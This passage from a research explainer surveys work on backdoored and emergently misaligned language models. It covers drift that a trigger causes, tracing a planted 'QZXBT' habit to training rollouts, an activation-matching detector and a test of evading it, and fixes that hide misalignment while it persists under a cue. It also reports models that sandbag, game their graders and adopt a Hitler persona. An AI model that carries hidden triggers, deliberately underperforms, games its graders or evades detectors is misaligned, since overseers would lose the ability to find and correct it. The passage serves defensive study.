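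The whole distribution of length and tone is more informative than the average. If a policy writes much longer answers to a tenth of prompts and slightly shorter ones to the rest, the average length may not change. A tester could look at which prompts had the largest changes in their answers. If those prompts all began with "How" or asked for an opinion, that would be a clue to the trigger.

Testing checkpoints from the training run may reveal more than testing only the final model. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment with the grader's paragraph, the leak had almost disappeared by the end of training. A tester with only the final model would have seen no sign of the backdoor, while someone who had sampled answers every few steps would have seen harmful compliance rise and fall. That change would be worth investigating before the model's release.

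### Tracing the cause

Once a developer suspects an attack, the most convincing test is to retrain without the suspect data and see whether the behaviour goes away. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) compared this test with methods that need less compute and are meant to identify the responsible training answers from their gradients. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and planted a habit of replying "QZXBT" to the made-up word "frobnitz". A short supervised warm-up introduced the association, and some answers containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus early in training.

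The gradient methods ranked the rewarded answers well above chance, but a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by gradient size did about as well, at 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. It matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three runs. The gradient methods had mostly found the steps in which the model was learning something, and could not identify which answers within those steps had taught the habit.

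In an earlier and nearly identical set-up, Nautiyal retrained the model without the answers that had received the bonus. The share of test prompts on which the habit appeared fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs. Removing the same number of other answers changed nothing.

Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in a small set of answers so that there would be something to find. A diffuse change may have no such set. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Nautiyal cites, found that the sources of sycophancy were spread across a preference dataset, and that filtering them out would have meant discarding much of the data. A poisoned reward model adds another step to the search, because the policy learned from its own answers, while the poison is in the comparisons that trained the reward model. Finding the most influential answers would lead the developer to the reward model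 but not to those comparisons.

Clarke and colleagues show that a developer can wrongly clear suspect data by training a model on it alone and checking whether the model misbehaves. They used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When the examples made up only a fifth of the data and clean answers to similar tasks made up the rest, the rate was 15.7% under that prompt and 4.5% under a normal assistant prompt. To see what a data source contributes, a developer therefore has to remove only that source from the full mixture.

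That takes a complete training run for each source, and the result can mislead if several sources contain poison. In Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack, removing the poison from either the fine-tuning data or the preference data would have been enough to stop the backdoor in most cases. A developer who removed one dataset and saw the backdoor disappear might stop there and keep using the other, which is also poisoned.

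### A detector for narrow triggers

Many detection methods look for a trigger rather than for drift. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes one that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then process ordinary prompts almost identically, so prompts on which they still differ may involve something the clean model had no chance to learn.

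The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by this remaining difference. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts, which didn't activate the backdoor, ranked first. A defender can therefore learn something about the trigger from prompts near it, without having to guess it exactly.

Across eight models with backdoors, including two from the contest to find hidden jailbreak triggers, the quality of the ranking was between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. The method also worked on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and on one that had learned to game its grading, but it found only weak signs of political censorship in two Chinese models. In their only test of evasion, the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the clean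 one internally, and the backdoor then fired on at most 48% of triggered prompts. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to the triggers, which makes the rankings look somewhat better than they might on a random collection of prompts.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the method on diffuse changes, and they place behaviour without a narrow trigger outside its scope. If the suspect model behaves oddly on ordinary prompts, the clean model will learn the same behaviour during matching and the difference will disappear. The "How" model would probably escape detection for this reason. Its answers to other questions were longer too, and any large collection of ordinary prompts includes many that begin with "How", so the clean model would learn to give longer answers to both kinds of question. Comparing answer lengths would be more likely than activation matching to catch this attack,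 though activation matching is more likely to catch a backdoor that affects only triggered prompts.

### Removing the drift and keeping the backdoor

A developer who notices spillover will probably try to train it away, but this can hide the backdoor without removing it. In the simple policy with two adjustable numbers, training with a cue of strength 1 raised the share of long answers from 50% to 98% on triggered prompts and to 88% on the rest. Suppose the developer sees the 88% and trains on ordinary prompts until the share is back at 50%. This changes only the number that affects all prompts, so it cancels only half of the increase in log-odds on triggered prompts, which still get a long answer 88% of the time. To bring triggered prompts back to 50% by training on ordinary prompts alone, the developer would have to push the share on ordinary prompts down to about 12%.

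Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in real models, using emergent misalignment rather than a planted backdoor. They tried common ways of preventing or repairing the misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on insecure code. They then asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They also asked the same questions with a harmless cue from the training data. The cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string in the first three rows of the table, and a note that the request was for teaching materials in the last.

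| Intervention | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat data mixed in, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary chat data mixed in, 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the insecure code | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Requests say the insecure code is for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

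Mixing in ordinary data hid the misalignment most effectively. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, compared with 25.0% when the cue was present. The topic of a question can also act as the cue. After training on recipes of which a fifth were poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip.

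Later training on ordinary chat repaired the model better than these results might suggest. With the cue, the rate fell to 0.41%, or about one answer in 250, and most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. That is still about ten times the rate without the cue, and the unmodified model's rate was zero.

The third intervention, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will misbehave only when given that instruction. In one experiment, models had learned to take on Hitler's persona when a question specified a certain answer format. Without inoculation, they gave his name as their own 31% of the time. With it, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the training instruction back. Some models also took on the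 persona again when given an instruction with the opposite meaning, which told them never to adopt an unexpected character.

So a behaviour that disappears from ordinary prompts may still appear under some condition. A better check is to build test prompts modelled on the data or reward that caused the drift. For OpenAI's goblins, the developer would test a repaired model both with and without the old Nerdy prompt. A developer who never found the cause can't build such prompts, and may not think to try anything that resembles an attacker's trigger.

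Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues say they don't cover reinforcement learning. The closest they came was fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately false answers to trivia questions, since in reinforcement learning a model also trains on its own answers. With the inoculation instruction present, 11.6% of its answers to the open questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers, so the effect was weaker but still present.

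They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who did use reinforcement learning, on models that had learned to exploit their graders. Safety training then removed the misaligned behaviour on tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.
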